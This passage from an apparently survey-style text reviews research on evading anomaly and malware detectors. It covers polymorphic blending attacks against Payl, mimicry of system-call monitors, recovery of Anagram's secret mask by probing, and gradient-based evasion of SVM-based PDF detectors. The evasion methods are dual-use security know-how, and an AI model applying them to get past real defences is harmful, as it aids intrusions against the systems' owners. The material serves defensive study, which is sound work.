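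Normal data contains no foreign sequences, so a defender cannot use it to choose the window length. Tan and Maxion write that an unnecessarily long window only requires more computing power. This is true if the training data includes every normal sequence. Otherwise, a longer window also causes more false alarms, because more harmless sequences will be missing from the training data.

### Matching byte frequencies

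Network detectors often use simple statistics because they have to process packets quickly. Payl, which Cretu and colleagues tested with cleaned training data, stores the average frequency f(x) of each byte value x in normal packets and its standard deviation σ(x), with a separate profile for each packet length. If g(x) is the frequency of x in a new packet, the packet's anomaly score is

Σ |g(x) − f(x)| / (σ(x) + α),

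where α is a constant that prevents division by zero. This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. The full version measures how far an item lies from the average, taking into account how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Payl treats the bytes as independent, which makes the score faster to compute.

A byte value that normally makes up 10% of a packet, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, adds about 3 points to the score of a packet in which it makes up 16%. A value that never occurs in normal packets has a standard deviation of zero, so even a few copies can raise the score sharply. Normal web traffic consists mainly of printable characters, while malicious machine code contains many other byte values.

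A polymorphic attack encrypts its code differently each time so that no fixed signature matches it. The encrypted bytes still differ in frequency from those in normal traffic, so Payl can detect them. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed how an attacker can encrypt the code so that its byte frequencies look normal.

In the attack scenario, the attacker controls a machine that already communicates with the target and builds a copy of Payl's profile by observing this traffic. In tests, the copy stabilised after 8 to 14 packets of a given length for single bytes and 18 to 40 for pairs of bytes.

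The attacker then replaces each byte value in the malicious code with one from normal traffic, matching the most frequent values in the code to the most frequent values in normal traffic. The packets also carry a decoding table and a short program that reverses the substitution on the target machine. The attacker cannot encrypt these parts, or the part that exploits the vulnerability, so the substitution has to compensate for their effect on the packets' byte frequencies.

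Padding removes the remaining differences. Since padding can only add bytes, the most overused byte determines how much the attacker needs. If δ is the largest value of g(x)/f(x) after substitution, code of L bytes must grow to δL bytes, and the attacker adds

L(δf(x) − g(x))

copies of each byte x. For example, suppose that 100 bytes of substituted code contain 50 a's, 30 b's and 20 c's, but normal traffic has 40% a's, 40% b's and 20% c's. Then δ = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Adding 20 b's and 5 c's gives 125 bytes with exactly the normal frequencies.

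Fogla and colleagues trained Payl on 14 days of web traffic to their university department and gave the attacker traffic from one more day. They disguised an attack on Windows Media Services with 558 bytes of malicious code. They set Payl's thresholds to detect every version of the attack that CLET produced. CLET is an earlier tool that adds padding but does not substitute bytes to match normal traffic. Their blended versions scored far below those thresholds.

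Splitting the code among more packets leaves more room for padding in each. The table shows how many packets the attacker needed to keep every packet below the alarm threshold, at different false positive rates per packet. Each figure is for the better of two methods, one that uses a single substitution for the whole attack and one that uses a separate substitution for each packet.

| Packet length | Payl model | 10% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
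|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 bytes | Single bytes | 17 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 418 bytes | Pairs | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 730 bytes | Single bytes | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 730 bytes | Pairs | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,460 bytes | Single bytes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,460 bytes | Pairs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Even a threshold that flagged a tenth of all normal packets did not stop the attack. Modelling pairs of bytes instead of single bytes helped little, and in some cases the attacker needed fewer packets. Pairs raised the attack's scores, but they also raised the scores of normal packets, so the threshold had to be higher. For packets of 1,460 bytes and a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold was 82 for single bytes and 531 for pairs. These results are for the first version of Payl. Fogla and colleagues expected the attack to work on a newer version with several profiles per packet length, but did not test this.

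### The difficulty of a perfect match

A good substitution is harder to find with byte pairs, because replacing one byte value changes every pair that contains it. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) ask whether an attacker can find such substitutions automatically for any detector that works like a finite automaton. They prove that it is NP-complete to find a one-to-one substitution for which the automaton accepts both the decoding table and the encrypted code.

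Fogla and Lee's proof starts from the logic problem 3-SAT, as does Ding and colleagues' proof for one-class SVMs. Each variable becomes a byte value in the attack code with two possible replacements, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a string of three such bytes. Of the eight ways to replace them, the automaton accepts the seven that make the clause true. An acceptable substitution for the whole attack therefore exists if and only if all the clauses can be true together. Fogla and Lee argue that matching the normal frequencies as closely as possible is at least as hard, and that finding a match within a fixed margin of the best one is also hard.

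The construction needs two byte values for each variable, so the 256 available values limit it to 128 variables. NP-completeness applies to problems whose size can grow without limit, but here the number of possible substitutions is fixed, though enormous. Strictly, the result therefore applies to an alphabet that can grow.

The proof gives a defender little protection because it covers only the worst case, whereas a real attacker faces one particular detector and only needs a score below its threshold. Fogla and Lee expressed the problem for single bytes as an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem, and gave it to a commercial solver. On a 2 GHz processor, the solver took 6.5 seconds on average to get within 0.2% of the best possible match. The simple method of pairing the most frequent bytes did almost as well.

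For byte pairs, the attack used hill climbing to find a substitution. The algorithm starts with a random substitution, tries every replacement for one byte value, keeps the best, and moves on to another byte value. When no single change improves the match, it randomises a few replacements and continues. Running 25,000 steps took about ten minutes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack needed two packets of 730 bytes to evade the single-byte model and three to evade the byte-pair model.

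The type of encryption also matters. When Fogla and Lee used XOR, which combines the code with a repeating key, the single-byte scores for the two shorter packet lengths were at least twice as high as with substitution. XOR cannot easily restrict the result to bytes that occur in normal traffic, but an attacker can choose substitution instead.

Fogla and Lee suggest using the attack to improve the detector. A defender would generate many blended attacks and find the byte pairs that are common in them and that raise the attacks' scores only a little but normal packets' scores a lot. Ignoring these pairs would lower the scores of normal packets more than those of attacks, so the defender could lower the threshold. They did not test this. Fogla and colleagues propose counting pairs of bytes that are a secret, random distance apart, an idea that Perdisci and colleagues developed into an ensemble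 of one-class SVMs.

### Adding call arguments

A detector that records only the names of system calls cannot distinguish opening a shared library for reading from opening the password file for writing. Wagner and Soto therefore recommended that detectors also model the arguments of calls and record which calls fail. In *Anomalous System Call Detection*, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues built a detector that models arguments, but it examines each call separately and ignores the order of calls.

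Several models check each text argument for unusual length, characters or structure, and a probabilistic model combines their results. If the arguments in training had an average length μ and a variance σ², the length model gives a longer argument of length l the value

σ²/(l − μ)²,

which is an upper bound on the probability of a deviation that large. With an average of 20 characters and a variance of 25, a file name of 70 characters gets 25/2,500, or 1%. Padding the argument only makes it more suspicious.

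On system-call logs from the 1999 DARPA evaluation, the new detector found all 25 buffer-overflow attacks and raised 39 false alarms over 127,635 calls. A detector based on call sequences missed three of the attacks and raised 208 false alarms. The attacks involved only four programs, and the simulated data may have made both detectors look better than they would on a real network. On the research group's own email server, the new detector raised 15 false alarms in five days.

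Mutz and colleagues also tested an attack on wuftpd, the server in Wagner and Soto's example. Their detector flagged 86 calls, 84 of them because of unusual arguments to execve, the call that starts another program. They point out that padding between these calls would not hide them. However, Wagner and Soto's final sequence does not use execve, so it would not cause those 84 alarms. It opens the password file, which has a short and ordinary name. The detector might still flag its padding, because many of the padding calls need invalid arguments. Mutz and colleagues did not test that sequence, and acknowledge that an attack could imitate normal arguments. They recommend combining their detector with one that models sequences, so that an attacker has to evade both.

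### Checking where a call comes from

Other detectors check the program's state at each system call. Some record the program counter, which shows where in the program the call came from. Others record the return addresses on the call stack, which show where each unfinished function will resume. If injected code makes a system call directly, the call comes from an unfamiliar address and raises an alarm. The attacker can instead jump to an instruction in the original program that makes the call, but the program then continues from there. This seemed to limit an attacker to one call, while most attacks need several.

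Gao, Reiter and Song measured how much checking return addresses helps a detector in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*. For four versions of FTP and web servers, they searched for the shortest undetected sequence of system calls that adds an administrator account. On one version of the Apache web server, the attack needed 28 calls to evade a detector that checked return addresses and remembered only the previous call. When the detector remembered two or more calls, no undetected sequence existed. An attacker also has to store all the forged addresses, which took several kilobytes for one FTP server and may not fit in the memory available for injected code. Reading the return addresses slowed compilation of the Linux kernel by about 6%.

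However, Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker can forge the addresses and regain control. The injected code writes a false call history onto the stack, then jumps to the program's own instruction for the system call. It also prepares the program's memory so that, after the detector checks the stack, the program overwrites one of its own return addresses and returns to the injected code. They demonstrated this on a small sample program. As a defence, they suggested placing functions at random addresses, although injected code might find these by searching the program's memory.

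Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, automated how an attacker regains control. Their tool analyses a program's machine code to find changes to its memory that will lead execution back to the attacker. It was usually enough to make one change to the table of addresses the program uses to call shared library functions.

They ran the tool from 100 random starting points in each of three real programs. It found a way to regain control from 83 of them in the Apache web server, 93 in an FTP server and 88 in a mail server. They carried out complete attacks only on three small sample programs, where they evaded detectors that check the program counter or the call stack. An attacker who can regain control after every call faces the same task as before, putting the calls in an acceptable order. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007), in *Static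 Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*, responded with a defence based on a map of the possible execution paths through the program.

### Appearance and effect

These attacks succeed because a detector restricts how an attack looks but not what it does, which determines the damage. A detector that records only the names of system calls cannot distinguish a failed call from a successful one. A blended packet has the byte frequencies of a web request until the target machine decrypts it and runs the code. A richer model shrinks Wagner and Soto's set A, the traces the detector accepts, but their set M contains every trace that achieves the attacker's goal, and the defender cannot list them all. Newer detectors that represent system activity as a graph have the same problem.

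Restricting what an attack can look like still makes attacks harder. Wagner and Soto had to give up the command shell, and checking return addresses ruled out some attacks. These restrictions require extra computation and often cause more false alarms. Fogla and colleagues note that a detector could examine what a packet's content means or does, but that this generally takes more computation than counting bytes, which matters on a fast network.

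Some harmful actions do not change the sequence of system calls. Kruegel and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter a variable that holds a file name so that the program opens the wrong file. The call still comes from the right place in the right order, so only a model of its arguments could detect the change. In an example from Wagner and Soto, a compromised mail program changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive, and even the arguments might look normal.

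## Combining several detectors and hiding their settings

Blending attacks worked against Payl because the attacker had only one set of byte statistics to match and could discover them. A defender can instead check each packet with several models that use different statistics, or keep some of the detector's settings secret.

### Eleven models of the same packet

Perdisci and colleagues combined eleven one-class SVMs that each use different features of the same packet. To extract these features, a detector slides a window of ν + 2 bytes along the payload and records only the first and last bytes, a pair separated by a gap of ν bytes. In the payload INDEX, a gap of 0 gives the adjacent pairs IN, ND, DE and EX, while a gap of 2 gives IE and NX.

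Each gap has 65,536 possible byte pairs, however long the window. The counts leave out the bytes in between, so the pair IE with a gap of 2 could come from any of 65,536 four-byte strings. The counts for one gap do not determine those for another, so each gap adds some information about the order of the bytes.

Perdisci and colleagues then reduce the 65,536 features for each gap to between 10 and 160 groups, using a clustering method from text classification. The method groups pairs by the probability that they come from normal traffic. Without attacks to train on, Perdisci and colleagues assume that attacks make up 1% of the data and contain all pairs equally often. For a pair w with frequency f(w) in the training traffic, the probability is then

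0.99 f(w) / (0.99 f(w) + 0.01/65,536).

The grouping depends only on f(w), so each group contains pairs that are about equally common in normal traffic. Each group's new feature is the total frequency of its pairs in a packet.

The ensemble has one SVM with a Gaussian kernel for each gap from 0 to 10, trained on the grouped features for that gap. It raises an alarm if at least six of the eleven SVMs reject a packet.

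### The test on web traffic

The test used five days of requests to a university department's web server in October 2004. The detectors trained on the first day's 384,389 packets. The other four days supplied 1,315,433 packets for measuring false positives, on the assumption that they contained no attacks. The 18 test attacks were buffer overflows totaling 126 packets. One was a three-packet blending attack that Fogla and colleagues had designed to evade the byte-pair version of Payl.

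An attack counts as detected if at least one of its packets raises an alarm. The last column of the table gives the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. This area is calculated from the share of attack packets detected, not the share of attacks.

| Detector | False positives, 17 attacks detected | False positives, all 18 detected | Area under curve |
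|---|---|---|---|
| Payl, single bytes | 0.15% | 4.02% | 0.73 |
| Payl, byte pairs | 0.02% | not reached at 11.25% | 0.9744 |
| One distance-based classifier, byte pairs in 10 groups | not given | about 0.1% | 0.9965 |
| Ensemble of 11 SVMs, 40 groups each | 0.004% | 0.49% | 0.9892 |

The ensemble detected the blending attack at a much lower false positive rate than either version of Payl. Its rate of 0.49% is still about 1,600 false alarms a day on this traffic, compared with about 12 at the setting that missed only the blending attack. Perdisci and colleagues tried no setting between 0.07% and 0.49%, so a somewhat lower rate might also have detected the attack.

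Voting barely improved accuracy. The best single SVM scored 0.9887, and the ensemble beat it by 0.0005, which is less than that SVM's score varied between repeated runs. Perdisci and colleagues also combined eleven classifiers that use Payl's simplified Mahalanobis distance. That ensemble scored at most 0.976, less than its best member, probably because its members made the same mistakes.

### Whether the ensemble is harder to evade

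The single classifier in the table, which is the best member of that second ensemble, had the highest score and detected the blending attack at about a fifth of the SVM ensemble's false positive rate. It uses the same byte pairs and distance formula as the byte-pair version of Payl, which missed the attack completely. The main difference is that it sorts the pairs into ten groups. Changing the features was therefore enough to detect an attack designed for the old ones, without any voting.

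Perdisci and colleagues reply that an attacker could easily adapt the blending attack to a single classifier. That is plausible, but they did not try adapting it to either a single classifier or the ensemble. The test shows that an attack designed for one detector can fail against another, but it does not show how hard it is to design an attack for the ensemble.

They argue that this would be hard because the SVMs vote, and an attacker has to satisfy six of the eleven, for example those with gaps from 0 to 5. A pair of bytes with a gap of 5 spans seven bytes. An attack with the same distribution of seven-byte strings as normal traffic would match its byte pairs at all six gaps, but there are 256⁷ possible strings of that length, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Fogla and colleagues' method of substituting bytes becomes less likely to succeed as the strings get longer.

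However, an attacker only has to get inside each SVM's boundary, not match the seven-byte strings. The six SVMs use only 240 features in total, one for each of the 40 groups at each gap. Replacing a pair with another from the same group leaves that group's feature unchanged. Evading all six SVMs is still harder than evading one, because changing a byte affects the pairs at every gap, but the figure of 256⁷ greatly overstates the difficulty.

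None of the ensemble's settings are secret, so an attacker who records similar traffic can train a copy and test attacks on it, as in the attacks on Payl. The attacker might not need to query the real detector at all.

Combining different learning algorithms may not help if they use the same features. Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, tested four detectors of web attacks (two decision trees, an SVM and a neural network). All four used simple features such as the number of times each character occurs. A surrogate model trained on similar data indicated that removing every lower-case "i" could evade detection. Capitalizing these letters in a database attack made all four detectors accept it, so a vote among them would have failed too. Converting all text to the same case before classifying it would prevent this evasion.

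### McPAD and the rules for combining scores

Perdisci and others developed the ensemble into McPAD, short for "multiple classifier payload-based anomaly detector". *McPAD* (Ariu, Giacinto and colleagues, 2009) reports accurate detection of attacks that carry malicious machine code, including polymorphic ones, at very low false positive rates. Its result for blending attacks is more limited, with a detection rate that was still relatively high in some cases.

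According to lecture slides from Stanford, McPAD can combine its classifiers by majority vote, or by converting each classifier's output into a probability and taking the average, product, minimum or maximum. The rule determines what an attacker has to achieve. If McPAD raises an alarm when the minimum is below a threshold, an attack must look normal to every classifier. If it uses the maximum, fooling one classifier is enough. If it uses the average, an attacker can make up for a poor match in one classifier with good matches in others.

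The strictest rule, which raises an alarm if any one classifier flags a packet, also causes the most false alarms. If eleven classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless packets, independently of one another, this rule would wrongly flag 5.4%. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same errors, which lowers this figure but also makes it easier for one attack to evade several classifiers.

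### Anagram's record of normal strings

*Anagram*, by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, replaces Payl's byte frequencies with a record of longer strings. During training, Anagram stores each distinct n-gram, such as a five-byte string, but not how often it occurs. It scores a packet by the share of its n-grams not seen in training. An unseen n-gram that also appears in a collection of known attacks counts five times.

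Leaving out the frequencies of byte strings made Anagram more accurate. In 90 hours of web traffic, about a third of the distinct five-byte strings occurred only once, which is too rare for a reliable estimate of their frequency. Using five-byte strings, Anagram detected every test attack with a false positive rate of 0.006% of packets, compared with 0.089% for a version that used frequencies.

Wang and colleagues adapted a blending attack to their own detector, Anagram. They padded the attack packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of normal n-grams. At least 15–20% of the n-grams in each packet still came from the attack code, and Anagram detected every version. The longest packets were the hardest to detect, and catching them required accepting a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

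A better attack might leave fewer new n-grams. In *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) say the decoder, the part of the code an attacker cannot encrypt, is typically 30–50 bytes long. They also describe a method for making attacks resemble normal traffic to detectors that model longer strings. If an attacker could make everything except a 50-byte decoder look normal, less than 4% of the five-byte strings in a 1,460-byte packet would be new. Wang and colleagues consider an even more extreme attack, with one instruction per packet. To catch it, Anagram would have to flag 10–25% of all packets.

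### A secret mask

Wang and colleagues added a secret setting, a random mask, to make padding less effective. Each installation generates its own mask, for example 100 zeros and ones, and repeats it along every packet. The mask splits the packet's bytes into two parts, those at the ones and those at the zeros. Anagram scores each part against the same model and uses the higher score. Each run of zeros or ones is at least ten digits long, because shorter runs would break up too many n-grams.

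Suppose 60 of a packet's 1,000 n-grams are new, which gives a score of 6%. If the mask divides the packet in half and all 60 fall in the same half, that half scores 12%. An attacker who does not know the mask cannot tell which padding will fall in the same part as the attack code. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the mask left the average false positive rate about the same, but the rate varied more from one mask to another.

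Pastrana Portillo showed how to recover the mask. The attacker must be able to send chosen payloads and learn whether each one raises an alarm. The attack then works as follows:

1. Start with a normal payload and insert ten bytes that rarely occur in normal traffic, such as control characters, at a position in the part to be mapped. If this raises an alarm, remove them one at a time until the alarm stops. One more rare byte in the same part would now raise it again.
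2. Insert a single rare byte at each position along the payload in turn. Positions that raise an alarm belong to the same part, and a change in the result marks a boundary in the mask.
3. Repeat this with other payloads and keep the boundaries that at least half of them indicate. A single payload can give a wrong result where it already contains a new n-gram.

With 40 payloads, this exactly recovered every two-part mask, the kind Wang and colleagues had tested. Pastrana Portillo also tried masks that divide a packet into three to seven parts. The average error was at most 8% with 40 payloads, but between 51% and 68% with ten.

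The number of queries is less clear, because Pastrana Portillo gives an average of between 100 and 6,000 but plots the results on a scale that runs to 400,000. The lower figure cannot be right for 40 payloads, because trying each of them with every position in a 128-byte mask alone takes 5,120 queries. The whole attack took 40 to 120 seconds on a local copy of Anagram.

Anagram can be easier to evade with a mask the attacker knows than with no mask. Cutting a packet into pieces and joining them creates new n-grams even in harmless traffic, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. The attacker can also place suspicious strings across the boundaries, where the mask splits them. Pastrana Portillo demonstrated this with a short script attack. The table gives the attack's anomaly scores, which can exceed 1 because strings from known attacks count five times.

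| Payload | Score without mask | Score with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| With ordinary padding | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| With padding planned around the mask | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The threshold with the mask was 0.55, so the planned version passed easily. By these figures, the version with ordinary padding would also have passed, although it raised an alarm when Anagram used no mask. In this example, the higher threshold had already weakened the detector, and knowing the mask only widened the attacker's margin.

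Attackers may not be able to make these queries in practice, because remote attackers do not normally find out which packets raise an alarm. Pastrana Portillo suggests that they might find out by using a compromised machine inside the network, measuring differences in response time, or getting access to the detector during a security audit. The queries could also attract attention. *When Not to Classify* (2018), which concerns image classifiers, argues that random probing queries are individually so unusual that an anomaly detector can easily flag them, but that an attacker with some genuine data can make stealthier ones. The mask attack starts from normal payloads, but it depends on raising many alarms.

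Using a new mask for every packet would stop this attack, because different queries would no longer test the same mask. Pastrana Portillo proposed this but did not test how it would affect detection. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014), the journal version of this work, calls Anagram's form of randomisation a "double-edged sword".

Another detector, KIDS, uses a secret key to divide a payload into words before computing features. Its designers reasoned that an attacker without the key could not imitate normal traffic. Other researchers later recovered the key with a small number of queries.

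### Choosing a classifier at random

A detector can also make a new random choice for each item. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, train a pool of decision trees and use a random subset of them each time. They want to stop attackers from concentrating on a few important features. In an ordinary random forest of 100 trees for spam filtering, nine of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 trees. They therefore penalise features that an attacker could change to make spam look harmless, so that the trees depend on a wider range.

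Yang and Chen give an example with three small trees. A spammer has to change one feature to evade the first tree, and two to get a majority of the three to accept the message. If the filter randomly picks the first two trees and requires both to accept the message, the spammer has to change three features. The extra protection in this example comes from requiring both trees to agree, which would also work if the trees weren't chosen at random. In experiments on spam and intrusion data, Yang and Chen found that their method made a random forest more robust.

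When a detector picks at random from a pool of models, the attacker has to learn which models are in the pool but not which one will be picked next, because an attack that evades all of them will pass either way. Random selection therefore cannot make evasion harder than requiring every model to accept each item would, although it may cause fewer false alarms.

An attack that evades only some of the models may get through by luck. Suppose that the detector picks one model at random for each item, and an attack evades a share q of them. The chance that at least one of t attempts passes is

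1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

If each attempt has a q = 0.2 chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. The attacker would probably also raise several alarms, so repeated attempts work best when failures have no consequences, as with spam. Randomness helps the defender if an attack needs ten packets in a row to pass, because the chance of that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

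A fresh random choice also makes each query less informative, but only to a limited extent. An attacker who repeats a query 100 times can estimate its chance of being accepted to within about 10 percentage points, then look for changes that increase that chance. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) studies defences for neural networks that also try to make a classifier harder to control by making it unpredictable.

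Spam filters were also an early test case for whether combining classifiers makes evasion harder in general. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) examined this question using the open-source filter SpamAssassin.

### One-and-a-half-class classifiers

A two-class detector only has to separate known attacks from harmless items, so it may accept items that resemble neither. Suppose that harmless programs have values between 2 and 4 for some feature, and malware has values between 6 and 9. A two-class SVM might put the boundary at 5 and accept everything below it, including a program with a value of −20. An attacker can evade the detector by making the value very low. A one-class detector would reject such a program, but it does not use the known malware, so it may place the boundary between the two groups less accurately.

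In *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, Biggio and Corona combine one-class and two-class classifiers. The combined boundary encloses the harmless data more tightly, while the known attacks help keep the detector accurate. They report better security against evasion in tests on spam and malware, without a significant loss of accuracy when there is no attack.

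The design restricts which changes will work instead of depending on a secret, so an attack has to resemble actual harmless items, not merely differ from known attacks. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2020), in *Improving the security of image manipulation detection...*, chose it for this reason to protect detectors of altered images against attackers with perfect knowledge. A mimicry attack that resembles harmless items can still pass. An attacker with a good collection of harmless items can also train a copy of the detector and may not need any queries.

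## Finding evasions by following the decision function

An attacker who knows how a detector computes its score can search for an evasion directly, instead of guessing what will look normal. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, treat this search as an optimisation problem. Starting from an attack x₀ that the detector catches, the attacker solves

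minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where g is the detector's score, positive for an alarm, and d measures how much the attacker has changed. In spam filtering, d might be the number of changed words. For a malicious file it might be the amount of added data, because larger files take longer to transfer and so infect fewer machines.

The attacker only needs a score below zero, but a slight change to the threshold could let a defender catch an attack that barely crosses the boundary. The attacker therefore lowers the score as far as the limit allows.

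### Descending the score

The gradient ∇g gives the rate at which the score rises as each feature increases. In gradient descent, the attacker repeatedly moves x a short distance against the gradient. If a step takes x outside the permitted region, the attacker moves it back to the edge. The search stops when further steps barely lower the score.

For a linear SVM, the gradient is the weight vector w, whatever the value of x. For an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, it is

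∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

A step against this gradient moves x away from malicious support vectors and towards harmless ones. Support vectors far from x have almost no effect, because their exponential terms are close to zero.

Many security features are counts or yes/no values, which cannot change by a fraction, so the attacker changes one feature at a time. At each step, the attacker chooses the feature with the largest gradient component among those that can change in the right direction.

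### An example with five indicators

Suppose a linear detector checks a program for five suspicious indicators. Each feature is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if absent, and the bias b is −2.5. The table shows the score of a program that starts with all five indicators as the attacker removes them in decreasing order of weight.

| Weights | All five present | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
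|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both detectors give the original program the same score, but evading the first takes one removal and evading the second takes three. Some SVMs spread their weights evenly for this reason.

Evenly distributed weights can also help the attacker. If the program cannot work without the first indicator, removing the other four leaves a score of 0.5 on the first detector, so the attack fails. On the second detector, the attacker can keep the first indicator and evade detection by removing any three of the others.

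Adding features does not help an attacker evade either detector, because neither has a negative weight. Most linear detectors have negative weights for features that are common in harmless items. If each extra copy of a harmless keyword lowered the score by 0.3, nine copies would let the program evade detection with all five indicators still in place.

### Empty regions and the density term

With a Gaussian kernel, gradient descent can stall far from the training data, where every similarity is close to zero, so the score is close to the constant b and the gradient almost vanishes. If b is negative, the detector accepts everything in this region, and the attacker only has to get away from known malware. If b is positive, the attack gets stuck there and still raises an alarm.

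Empty regions also cause problems for an attacker who uses a surrogate model to plan the attack. No training data constrains the scores there, so the surrogate may accept an item that the real detector rejects.

Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the attack towards known harmless items:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), subject to the same limit.

The sum runs over n harmless items and estimates how densely harmless data fills the space around x. The number h sets how far each item's pull reaches, and λ sets how strong the pull is. Biggio and colleagues compare the sum's effect to that of a mimicry attack.

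An attack on a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s illustrates the difference. Without the density term, descent soon turned a 3 into an image that the SVM classified as a 7, although it looked little like a 7. With the term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, but the score fell more slowly. The density term can therefore use up the attacker's permitted changes. It can also lead the attack past a closer point that the detector would have accepted, if that point lies in an empty region.

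### The test on malicious PDFs

Biggio and colleagues then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects, and keywords in the file indicate what each object is. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred and capped each count at 100.

Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but the format makes it easy to append a new version of the document with extra objects. The attacker could therefore only increase the keyword counts, and d_max was the number of keywords added, from 0 to 50. Biggio and colleagues consider the resulting counts easy to turn back into a real file, unlike the n-gram frequencies of a network packet.

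The data consisted of 500 malicious files from the Contagio collection and 500 harmless files from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into equal training and test sets, and averaged the results over five splits. They set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.5%, which is roughly one false alarm per test set, since each had about 250 harmless files.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade the linear SVM almost every time by adding only 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. Because the gradient of a linear SVM is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in harmless files. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade, but they also missed more malicious files as the number of additions grew.

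In the partial-knowledge test, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model or its training data. The attacker collected 100 other files, recorded how the real detector classified each one, and trained a surrogate classifier on the results. Attacks planned on this surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks planned with full knowledge.

The density term had mixed effects. It made attacks on the linear SVM less successful because they took a less direct route. When the attacker had full knowledge, it made attacks on a Gaussian-kernel SVM with γ = 1 much more successful. In their later evaluation of SVMs, however, Biggio and colleagues noted no significant improvement when the attacker used a surrogate to plan the attack on that SVM. This is surprising, because the term was added partly because surrogates are unreliable in empty regions.

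The density term had its largest effect on neural networks. Without it, they seemed much more robust than the SVMs, but only because the search stalled on plateaus after a few steps. Adding the term let the search get past these plateaus.

### Failed searches and real robustness

A detector can thus look robust because the search for evasions is poor. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied how far this distorts tests of Gaussian-kernel SVMs. They varied γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and counted an attack as successful if the SVM misclassified the item within 30 steps. The table shows some of their results for two-class SVMs.

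| Attempted change | γ | Accuracy without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 to 2 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Digit 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% |
| Digit 3 to 4 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Digit 3 to 4 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| Spam to non-spam | 0.2 | 91.3% | 41.8% |
| Spam to non-spam | 100 | 91.4% | 13.3% |

A larger γ widens the plateau between the classes, where descent gets trapped or even turns away from the boundary. Descent always succeeded against linear SVMs, which have no plateaus. A defender might therefore conclude that a larger γ protects against evasion with almost no drawback.

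Han and Rubinstein then tried another search on SVMs that score an image for each of the ten digits. Ordinary descent lowers the correct digit's score but often lowers the runner-up's too, so the correct digit stays ahead. The new search lowers the ratio of the two scores. With γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, while the average change to an image stayed about the same. On a second collection of digits, the rate rose from 38% to 71%, so the earlier search had understated how vulnerable these SVMs were.

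The ratio is useless against a two-class detector because one score is the negative of the other, so the ratio is always −1. The low success rates in the table may therefore reflect either robustness or just a weak search. Han and Rubinstein's version of descent also left out the density term, which had helped against a Gaussian-kernel SVM in the PDF test.

They also propose a way to predict a model's vulnerability without attacking it, by measuring the share of support vectors that lie within 2/√γ of a support vector from the opposite class. This share fell along with the success rate of descent. It therefore predicts whether descent will work, not whether an evasion exists.

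### Why attacks on a copy work on the original

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, consider an attacker who cannot query the detector at all and has to plan the whole attack on a surrogate. For a small change of length ε, the best direction is against the surrogate's gradient. To a first approximation, this lowers the real detector's score by

ε × ‖∇g‖ × cos θ,

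where ∇g is the real detector's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full knowledge would lower the score by ε‖∇g‖. If cos θ is 0.8, the surrogate attack therefore achieves 80% of that effect. A defender can reduce the damage in both cases by training a model with smaller gradients, for example through stronger regularisation.

In tests on digits, faces and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks usually transferred better from simpler surrogates. A complex model's score can have many small dips that depend on its particular training data, and an attack that ends in one of them may fail against another model, even one of the same type. Biggio and colleagues had trained their PDF surrogates with C = 100 to match the real detector's answers closely, which may have made their attacks transfer less well.

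Attacks that go far beyond the surrogate's boundary also transfer better, because they still succeed if the real boundary is in a slightly different place. When Han and Rubinstein trained five Gaussian-kernel SVMs on separate sets of digits, between 65% and 72% of the attacks built against one also evaded another.

### Searching with only yes-or-no answers

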